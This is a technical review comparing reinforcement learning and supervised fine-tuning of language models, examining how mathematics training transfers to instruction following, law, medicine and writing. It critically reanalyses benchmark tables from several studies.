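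A judge that usually agrees with experts can still produce a misleading result if its errors favor one model. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of letters and prefer the trained model's letter in 50 and the base model's in the other 50. A judge agrees with them on 90 pairs, and in the other 10 it prefers the trained model's more polished letter. The judge's choices then give the trained model a 60–40 win, although the experts found no overall difference. Evaluators should therefore check whether the judge's errors favor one of the models being compared, which they can't learn from an agreement rate calculated on other models' letters.

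Blind grading by experts avoids relying on a model to judge quality. But experts can be swayed by polish and length too, and a visible chain of thought would reveal which model wrote the response. Expert grading is also slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. With 100 independent comparisons, a win rate of 55% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so that result is compatible with no difference between the models. Halving the standard error would take 400 comparisons.

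## Reinforcement learning compared with imitating worked solutions

A developer with a collection of mathematics problems can reward a model for solving them (reinforcement learning, or RL) or train it to imitate a stronger model's solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made an early claim about how the two methods differ. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, RL coped better than SFT when the rules or images changed in arithmetic and navigation tasks. Those tests were close variants of the training tasks, so the results are evidence about near transfer. Huan and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks that have little to do with mathematics.

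### Released models

"Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?" first examines more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. For 15 of them, it reports a Transferability Index, which measures how well gains in math carry over to other tasks. On the non-reasoning tests, all nine models trained to imitate worked solutions did worse than the models they started from, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning did better. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 83.8% to 59.8%.

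The two groups had different starting points, so this pattern is not decisive. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models began as base models. Instruction-tuned models start with higher scores, so their scores can fall further. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 80.0% on IFEval with instruction tuning and 47.4% without it. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which began as a mathematics base model, improved from 32.2% to 46.3% after SFT.

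One pair in the audit avoids this problem. General-Reasoner was trained with RL from Qwen3-14B-Base. Huan and colleagues trained an SFT counterpart from the same base on answers to the same questions, which also cover subjects such as chemistry and business. The base model scored 69.2% on IFEval, the RL version 72.0% and the SFT version 31.7%.

### One base model and the same mathematics problems

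In their controlled study, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base using 47,000 mathematics problems. In the RL run, the model generated 16 responses to each problem. For the two SFT runs, the larger Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers.

| Test (% correct) | Base | RL | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
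| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

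RL and SFT on long reasoning gave similar results in mathematics and science but differed elsewhere. RL raised the model's programming score by 11 points, while SFT lowered it. Across the four "other reasoning" tests, the RL model averaged 51.0% and the SFT model with long reasoning 45.3%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following with about 500 prompts, the RL model gained 0.8 points and both SFT models lost about 27. The RL result is good evidence that the model kept its ability to follow instructions, but hardly any evidence that training on mathematics improved it.

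The size of the SFT losses is less certain. The finished Qwen3-14B scored 90.5% on IFEval without a chain of thought and 42.9% with one. The SFT model trained on solutions with long reasoning scored 42.3%, so answering with a chain of thought could account for its whole drop. That doesn't explain the result for the other SFT model, which learned from solutions without long reasoning and did just as badly.

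The MC-TACO results are harder to trust because two models in the survey scored exactly 33.9% and two others exactly 66.1%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if one pair gave the same answer to every question and the other pair always gave the opposite answer. The SFT model without long reasoning is one of the two at 66.1%, so its seemingly good score may not reflect any common sense about time.

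The RL and SFT runs also differed in the amount of training data and the learning rate. Over 140 steps of 512 problems, the RL model learned from about 1.15 million of its own responses, while each SFT model learned from roughly 70,000 solutions. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. These settings are ordinary for each method, but the experiment tested only one per method, so it can't show how much of the damage SFT with smaller updates would have avoided.

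In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models trained in the same way separate tests for skills such as calculation, listing every case and finding an error. RL kept these skills more evenly balanced than SFT, which strengthened a few and pushed others below the base model's level. Both methods transferred weakly at best to non-reasoning tasks. Huan also co-wrote this paper, so it is more a closer look at the earlier result than an independent check on it.

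### Imitating long solutions

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that both RL and SFT with long reasoning chains generalized. They write in their discussion that only SFT with long reasoning chains did so consistently, which seems to exclude RL, but the alternatives they mention there are SFT on short solutions and further pretraining on mathematical text.

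Zhou and colleagues' best case for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on just 817 worked mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 73.1% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and from 26.4% to 44.5% on a set of logic puzzles. Its average response on LogiQA grew from 414 tokens to 2,303. They then took the training examples of a similar model, s1.1, and had GPT-4o shorten the solutions. The model scored 73.9% on LogiQA when trained on the original solutions but 59.6% when trained on the shortened ones, which was lower than its score before any of this training.

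Training on 817 mathematics problems probably led the model to answer at greater length, which it could already do, rather than teaching it much about logic. This is still useful transfer, but it differs from learning a new skill.

RL raised the LogiQA score of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 54.8% to 63.9% with almost no change in response length. This gain can't be compared fairly with LIMO's, though, because the RL run began from a base model, which may have gained partly by learning to present its answers properly. Every test in the comparison also measures reasoning with fixed-answer questions, so the results provide little evidence about losses in conversation. In Huan and colleagues' audit, LIMO lost only 3 points on IFEval, while s1.1, trained from the same model on 1,000 examples, lost 26. The damage from SFT evidently depends heavily on which solutions the model imitates.

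### How far each method moves the model

The usual explanation for the difference is that a model learning from its own responses doesn't have to change as much. Researchers measure the change with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability for it, then

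$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \ln \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly and large when the trained model almost never produces responses that the base model often produces.

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem by algebra 60% of the time and by searching through the possibilities 10% of the time, and fails the other 30%. RL rewards both successful methods, so the model might end up at 84% algebra, 14% search and 2% failure. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always searches, it might end up at 1% algebra, 97% search and 2% failure, having replaced a method that already worked. Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model is 0.58 after RL and 3.04 after imitation.

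Huan and colleagues measured their RL model's KL divergence from the base model as 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval. The divergences were much larger for the SFT model without long reasoning, at 0.372 and 0.283. They also checked how highly the base model ranked each token that the trained models wrote. The average difference in rank was about 1 place for the RL model and 10.6 for that SFT model. When the other SFT model tried to write the resignation email, the tokens that shifted included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in its mathematics solutions.

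Their third measurement fits the explanation less well. They reduced the models' internal states to two dimensions and measured how far training shifted them. On the non-reasoning tasks, the RL model shifted by 36.9 and the SFT model with long reasoning by 38.2, yet their IFEval scores are 28 points apart. DAPO-Qwen-32B shifted by only 1.1 and lost 24 points, so a small shift doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

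Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the KL explanation more directly. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and older abilities, which addresses the concern about relying on a single learning rate. RL left the older abilities nearly intact as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only with much larger losses in older abilities, and the trade-off was worst when the new task was mathematics.

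They then built a miniature version in which they could control everything. A small network learned to recognize pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and then practiced telling even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many ways to be right. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. (In the language models the figure was 71%.)

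In the most informative run, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT on the set of correct labels closest to what the model already did, and it forgot less than the model trained with RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In both cases the examples came from outside the model, so forgetting apparently depends on how close the examples are to the model's existing behavior. Training a model on its own samples is a convenient way to keep them close. In their 2026 abstract, Huan and colleagues likewise credit the use of a model's own samples, even when the training signal is supervised.

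This explains well why RL does less damage, but not why practice in mathematics would make anything else better. A model that never changed would have a KL divergence of zero and forget nothing, but it wouldn't improve either.

### The experiment repeated with a second base model

Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on nearly the same mathematics data, with Qwen3-14B-Base and with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. A selection of their scores shows how much the outcome depended on the model:

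| Test (%) | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 38.7 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
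| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

After RL, Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Two of those differences involve changes of less than a point, but others are large. On ToolUse, which tests whether a model can call a program in the required format, Qwen lost 8 points and Gemma gained 9. In one case, the Qwen base model made a single correct call for facts about axolotls. The RL version made the same call, but then invented further steps and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

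The split may also have causes other than the choice of base model. Gemma was already instruction-tuned, and it gained only two or three points on AIME 2024 and MATH500, so it seems to have learned little from the practice.

These results also weaken the simple claim that RL is better. Qwen's SFT model scored 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47.3% for the RL model and 49.7% for another RL model trained on code as well. On AIME 2024, the SFT model scored nearly twice as high as the RL model. Huan and colleagues, starting from the same base model, found RL slightly ahead on both tests. RL also lowered Qwen's IFEval score by almost 7 points here, whereas the earlier study found no loss.

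The ACPBench scores also support the suspicion that the grader in the earlier study couldn't read many of the base model's answers. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% before RL and Huan and colleagues measured 10.7%, but their scores after RL are almost identical (66.1% and 65.4%), so most of the 55-point gain in the earlier study was probably not transfer.

SFT still did far more damage overall. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on 10 of them. But the SFT scores of exactly zero on HaluEval were again probably due to the form of the answers. HEAD-QA is a cleaner test of retained knowledge because the evaluators compared the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options, so the model didn't have to write an answer. SFT made no real difference to Qwen's score on that test and lowered Gemma's by about 5 points. Much of what researchers call forgetting may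 therefore be a failure to answer in a usable form, which is still a problem for someone who needs a multiple-choice letter but is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

### How a preference for one strategy spreads

Cheng and colleagues express their account of strategies as a mathematical model of training. In this model, practicing one task changes the odds that a language model uses one strategy rather than another. That change carries over to a new task to the extent that the language model represents the two tasks similarly.

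Suppose a model can approach a problem by checking everything or by asking what matters most, and RL changes how often it uses each strategy but not how well. On the practice problems, RL raises the odds of checking everything from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16. A tenant then asks about a lease, and the overlap between that question and the practice problems is one half, so the odds on the lease question rise by a factor of 16 to the power of one half, which is 4. If the model used to check everything 30% of the time, it now does so 63% of the time. When the lease contains a contradiction that only a full check would find, the chance of good advice rises from 30% to 63%. When the lease is consistent and everything depends on the tenant's plans, the chance falls from 70% to 37%.

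RL preserves the base model's preferences among the strategies that succeed in practice, whereas imitation shifts them toward the teacher's. The teacher in these experiments was a Qwen model, which may be why imitating it harmed Gemma more.

The proofs need strong assumptions:

- All tasks share one fixed list of strategies, and the model picks one before it works out an answer.
- The model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed during training.
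- The practice problems do not overlap with each other. (Cheng and colleagues say a weaker condition would do.)
- A very slight penalty discourages the model from moving away from its base.
- For the predictions about success on a new task, practice has no effect on how well the model carries out a strategy there.

Real models change their representations and switch strategies halfway through a response. The theory also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can show that a change in preferences among them would be enough to produce gains and losses, but not that training never adds a strategy.

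Cheng and colleagues tested whether preferences change by taking 16 responses to each of 240 questions from both the Qwen base model and the RL model. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped similar ones, and a second model checked the work. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 after RL (95% confidence interval for the drop: 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while all 16 RL responses used the same one. But 12.7% of the RL responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question.

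This is decent evidence that RL narrows the range of approaches a model takes to a problem. But all 240 questions came from mathematics, science and programming, and nobody has yet counted the strategies such a model uses when it writes letters or legal advice.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL teaches a model anything new by giving each model many attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more than its RL version when both had 128 attempts.

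Lucky guesses could produce this result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and that distillation from a stronger model can add new ones. This is nearly the reverse of the claim in Chu and colleagues' title, although Yue and colleagues measured coverage of hard problems, while Chu and colleagues measured performance under changed rules.

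Cheng and colleagues found that the pattern isn't universal. With 1,024 attempts, mathematics RL reduced Qwen's coverage of AIME 2024 from 27 of the 30 problems to 25, but raised its coverage of AIME 2025 from 23 to 25. Those changes are too small to mean much. Coverage rose more on BoxNet, a planning task on which the base model rarely succeeded, from 34 to 51 of 100 problems.

RL can greatly change a model's success rate on individual problems. One programming question asks for a sum over pairs of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. After RL on mathematics and code, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. This drop is unlikely to be bad luck, and a change in the strategies the model favors would produce this kind of loss. On another question, the model went from no correct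 answers to 74.

The base model's wider coverage has some practical value for checkable work, because a developer can generate a thousand attempts and use a program to find a good one. A tenant who asks for a letter usually reads only one draft, and there is no checker to pick out a good letter from a thousand. The tenant therefore benefits if training makes a rare good approach common, whether or not the ability is new, and is worse off if training makes that approach rare, even though the model may still be able to produce it.

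## Transfer to other subjects with fixed answers

Law, finance and medicine all have exam-style questions with known answers, so a program can mark a model's answers much as it marks algebra. These questions leave out a lot of what lawyers and doctors do, but they avoid the problems of judging open-ended work. If training in mathematics builds a general reasoning skill, it should raise scores on these questions too.

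### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues searched 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for those trained with reinforcement learning on disclosed data. After adding other sizes of the models they chose, they had 18. They compared each with its starting model on 16 benchmarks. Four cover mathematics and seven cover programming. The other five, which they call knowledge-intensive, cover medicine (PubMedQA and MedQA), law (LegalBench), finance (FinBench) and checking statements against tables (TabFact).

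Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points on the kind of task a model had practiced and fell by an average of 3.19 points on other kinds. Models that had practiced mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests.

Eight of the 18 models got worse at what they had practiced, so they can't be used to measure how far gains transfer. Of the ten that improved, only four also improved in other subjects, and the ten models' median change in those subjects was −0.7 points. Excluding the eight therefore doesn't change the broad conclusion that these models don't reliably improve outside the subjects they practiced.

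The −0.27 is less reliable because it averages large changes in opposite directions. On TabFact, a set of true-or-false statements, Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64.2% to 7.1%, while the 14B Absolute Zero Reasoner rose from 4.3% to 64.7%. Scores as far below chance as 7.1% and 4.3% again suggest that the grading program couldn't read many answers.

A cleaner comparison uses the seven models that began as DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which already gave readable answers. All seven had practiced mathematics, code or both. On average they gained 1.4 points on PubMedQA and 0.4 on TabFact, and lost 1.3 on MedQA, 0.4 on LegalBench and 7.0 on FinBench. Three models caused the loss in finance, each dropping by between 13 and 26 points. For law and medicine, the practice made almost no difference. (Five of the seven share the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, so they count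 for less than seven independent cases.)

### Three runs of 40,000 problems

Released models differ in their data, training rule and settings, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in the same way, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming and one on questions from many other subjects, with mathematics, code and simple fact recall filtered out.

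| Test (% correct) | Before | Mathematics run | Code run | Knowledge run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
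| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

The mathematics run gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points elsewhere. Almost all of that loss comes from FinBench, while performance in law did not change. Hu and colleagues' pooled averages imply that LegalBench supplies roughly 63% of the knowledge-intensive answers, FinBench about 26%, and the two medical tests together only about 2%, so even a large improvement in medicine would hardly change the average.

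The starting model also limits the conclusion, because it had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions and may have gained whatever general benefit long reasoning brings before the experiment began. These runs measure what further practice adds. The model is also small. It scored 26.1% on MedQA, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, and better reasoning can't help much with medical facts that a model doesn't have.

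Some of the effects are also smaller than the variation between similar runs. Hu and colleagues trained another copy on mathematics for longer and tested it along the way. After one pass through the problems, it scored 72.6% on MATH-500 and 30.8% on MedQA, while the main run scored 87.1% and 23.3% at the same stage. Training had raised the MedQA score in the longer run but lowered it in the main run. The longer run supports their claim that more training narrows a model's abilities, since its average score outside mathematics had fallen by 0.31 points after 100 steps and by 1.47 after 1,200.

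When Hu and colleagues switched to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on mathematics raised scores outside mathematics by 1.41 points. They count this as agreeing with their earlier result because the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was about five points for both models. But that gap doesn't show whether anything transferred, and the Llama model improved on several subjects it wasn't trained on. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine. It presumably got better either at reasoning with facts it already had or at giving an answer the scoring program could read, but the published scores don't show which.

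Results were most consistent on LegalBench, where all ten models trained in these experiments scored between 58.0% and 59.1%, whatever they had practiced. The two starting models, which came from different companies and differed in size, scored 58.6% and 58.7%. The test may be poor at telling small models apart, in which case these scores don't show whether the gains reach law. Larger models in the survey scored around 82%.

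### Why knowledge questions might help mathematics

The knowledge run improved mathematics scores by about 1.4 points overall, even though its scores on knowledge-intensive tests fell. The mathematics run produced no comparable gain in knowledge. Among the released models, those trained on knowledge-intensive data gained an average of 21.40 points in mathematics and 12.16 in code.

Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning is the broader skill. Messy legal questions sometimes require a strict chain of steps, so practice on them also exercises the steps that mathematics needs. Solving an equation rarely requires weighing conflicting evidence, which would explain why training on unstructured reasoning helps with mathematics but not the reverse.

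To support their division of subjects, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, executing, verifying and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in different subjects using the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergence in both directions:

$$J(P,Q) = \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

A small value means two subjects use a similar mix. The value was 0.18 for mathematics and code, 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 for code and knowledge.

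These figures fit the transfer between mathematics and code but explain little else. The divergence measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain a benefit that runs only one way. It also implies that training on mathematics should help with knowledge questions more than training on code does, yet the code run scored higher than the mathematics run on LegalBench, FinBench and PubMedQA. The average divergence between pairs of knowledge-intensive benchmarks was 0.19, almost the same as between mathematics and code, but training on one knowledge subject didn't carry over to the others.

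The evidence for the one-way benefit is also weak. About half of the 1.4-point gain comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Both finance models got worse at mathematics overall, so the 21.40-point average can't come from them. It depends heavily on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which Hu and colleagues list as trained to follow instructions. That model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. A rise that large probably means that Nvidia, its developer, also trained it on mathematics between the two versions.

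Any remaining effect may have a simpler explanation. The model may have already learned a lot of mathematics in its first round of training, so that practice on almost any checkable problem, not just knowledge questions, would help it use some of what it learned. Questions about finance or medicine may be harder to improve because they often depend on facts, which a reward for correct answers doesn't supply. To test this explanation, researchers need to train models on several subjects and see which ones improve regardless of what the model practiced.

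### Subjects that improve with almost any practice

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. (This is a different study from the one on strategies by Cheng, Huang and colleagues.) They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tabular. The logic problems are mainly puzzles, such as working out the order of up to 50 objects from clues. In simulation, the model predicts a program's output without running it, and in tabular, it answers questions about tables.

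One study trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from each subject. Training on mathematics, code or science also improved scores in the other two. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only when the model trained on that subject directly. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes.

The gains in mathematics, code and science could have come from better formatting, since these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Cheng, Hao and colleagues continued each run until its scores leveled off, so that every model had time to learn this, and they found the same result in the larger model, which followed instructions better from the start. These checks make formatting a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because answer formats differ between subjects and a model trained on only one subject sees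 only some of them.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues explain the split by what was in the models' pretraining data. Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on one can bring out ability in another. Logic puzzles and program simulation were rarer, so the model had to learn them. In the preprint, they took this as a sign that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, they dropped that claim and said only that several factors affect transfer. The caution seems right, since they inferred how common each subject was from general knowledge of the training data and didn't measure it.

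In the same study, removing problems that were too easy or too hard improved performance in the practiced subject but reduced transfer to others. A developer who chooses practice problems to get the best mathematics score may therefore get less improvement in other subjects.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much the same split with a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained copies on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic (puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth) and a mixed set of other puzzles. The scores here compare the first training step with the last:

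| Practiced subject | MATH500 | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised mathematics scores by 24.2 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics itself (25.7). Training on mathematics raised logic scores by only 9 points. The puzzles probably don't teach algebra, so the result supports the idea that the model already knew the mathematics and needed some kind of practice to use it. This also makes the result of the knowledge run seem less mysterious.

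These studies count against a strong version of the general-skill view. Logic puzzles have exact answers and strict rules, so they are about as close to mathematical reasoning as a non-mathematical task can be. If practice in mathematics trained a general ability to reason step by step, performance on these puzzles should have been among the first to improve.

### The order of practice

A developer who wants a model to be good at several subjects can mix the problems together or train on one subject after another. Yang and colleagues tried both, and the order turned out to matter a lot:

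| Practice (% correct) | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

(The paper prints 69.99 as the average in the second row, but the three scores give 69.3.)

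The interference was also lopsided. A model that practiced science and then mathematics scored 25.4% on science, 12.9 points below a model that practiced only science. A model that practiced mathematics and then science scored 2.5 points above the science-only model. Practicing science lowered logic scores by 5.1 points when it came after logic and by 7.6 points when it came before, while practicing logic barely affected science scores.

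The drop in science scores may exaggerate what the model lost. GPQA, the science test, gives four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, and the model that practiced only mathematics finished at 19.6%, still below guessing. Yang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions for science practice, so the model probably learned, in part, to pick one of the options. Later practice in mathematics could have weakened that habit without removing any scientific knowledge. Evaluation settings also make a large difference in this study. The model that practiced only mathematics scored 66.3% on MATH500 at the end of training but 82.8% in the comparison of training orders.

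Mixing the subjects looks like the safest choice here, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues also favor it. In Hu and colleagues' mixed run, however, code improved by 1.91 points but mathematics fell by 3.62, and the MATH-500 score dropped from 84.2% to 66.0%. They kept the total at 40,000 problems, so each subject had a third as many problems as in its own run. Yang and colleagues combined their full sets, so the mixed model presumably trained as much on each subject as the separate models did.

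### When mathematics is the strongest source

*Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used only mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and let the model write and run short programs as it worked. The 7B model scored 50.3% on TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, compared with 41.4% for Qwen's instruction-tuned model without the tool. On WebInstruct, a broad set that includes physics, business and philosophy, the scores were 73.6% and 60.4%. On GPQA the difference was only about three points.

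The instruction-tuned model did worse on all three tests when it had the tool but no practice with it, so access alone wasn't enough. The habit that carried over was probably turning a problem into a calculation and having a program do it. This helps with finding the pressure of a gas in a chemistry question, but less with deciding which of two readings of a contract is more reasonable.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its results contrast with those of Hu and colleagues' study, which Zhu and Kang also worked on. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or database queries, and tested each copy on the other subjects. Training on mathematics transferred best and improved scores in all three other subjects. It helped most on general knowledge,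 a collection that includes MedQA and LegalBench, where the model's score rose by 25.9 points.

That number is a guaranteed minimum. Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy on $m$ questions with $n$ responses to each, then subtract an allowance for luck. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

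With 4,096 questions, 64 responses to each and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 2.4 points, so the measured gain was around 28 points, which is too large for luck in the choice of questions to explain.

The training method gives a clue to the cause of this transfer. The researchers first trained a larger set of weights on mathematics, then compressed the result into 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The compressed update takes up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, which is about the size of a long paragraph of text. An update that small can hold almost no knowledge of medicine or law, so it must have changed how the model used knowledge it already had, or how it presented its answers.

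There is a serious possibility that practice in mathematics raised the general-knowledge score just by teaching the model to present its answers as the grader required. The grader accepted an answer only inside a particular marker. Mathematics and general knowledge used the same marker, while programming and database queries used other formats. Responses also had to fit within 4,096 tokens.

This could also explain why the result differs from Hu and colleagues' main runs. Their starting model had already learned from another model's worked solutions to reason at length and finish with an answer, so it had less of this to learn from practice in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues' model may have had more to learn. A control run that rewarded only format would help test this explanation.

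Zhu and colleagues also disagree with the other studies about transfer into mathematics, which they describe as neutral or negative. Practice on database queries lowered their model's guaranteed accuracy in mathematics by 4.0 points. So practice in other subjects doesn't always improve a model's mathematics. The size of any improvement probably depends on how much of its mathematical ability the model can use before the practice begins.

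## Writing and conversation: what a checker's reward leaves out

The launch of o1 in September 2024 gave an early sign that reasoning training might not help with writing. OpenAI gave open-ended prompts to o1-preview, an early version of the model, and to the older GPT-4o, then asked human trainers which of the anonymized responses they preferred. The trainers chose o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing".

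Later models show no steady trend. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was hard to read. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. He explained that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. But Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.3 on a creative-writing test reported by Bhaskar and colleagues, compared with 77.8 for GPT-4o. Sudowrite (2026), which sells writing software to authors, thought after early tests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sounded a bit more human than earlier GPT models.

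Reasoning models can write well, but comparisons between products don't show how practice in mathematics affected their writing. If Altman is right that OpenAI neglected writing, that neglect could have made the prose worse even if the practice in mathematics did no harm.

### Changing the problems and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on three collections of prompts: competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and ordinary chatbot requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat requests concern mathematics. They used either a checker or a reward model to reward answers in the first two collections, and only the reward model for the chat requests.

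The conversation tests were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, a model judge compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is the win rate. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for response length.

| Practice and reward (%) | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
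| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
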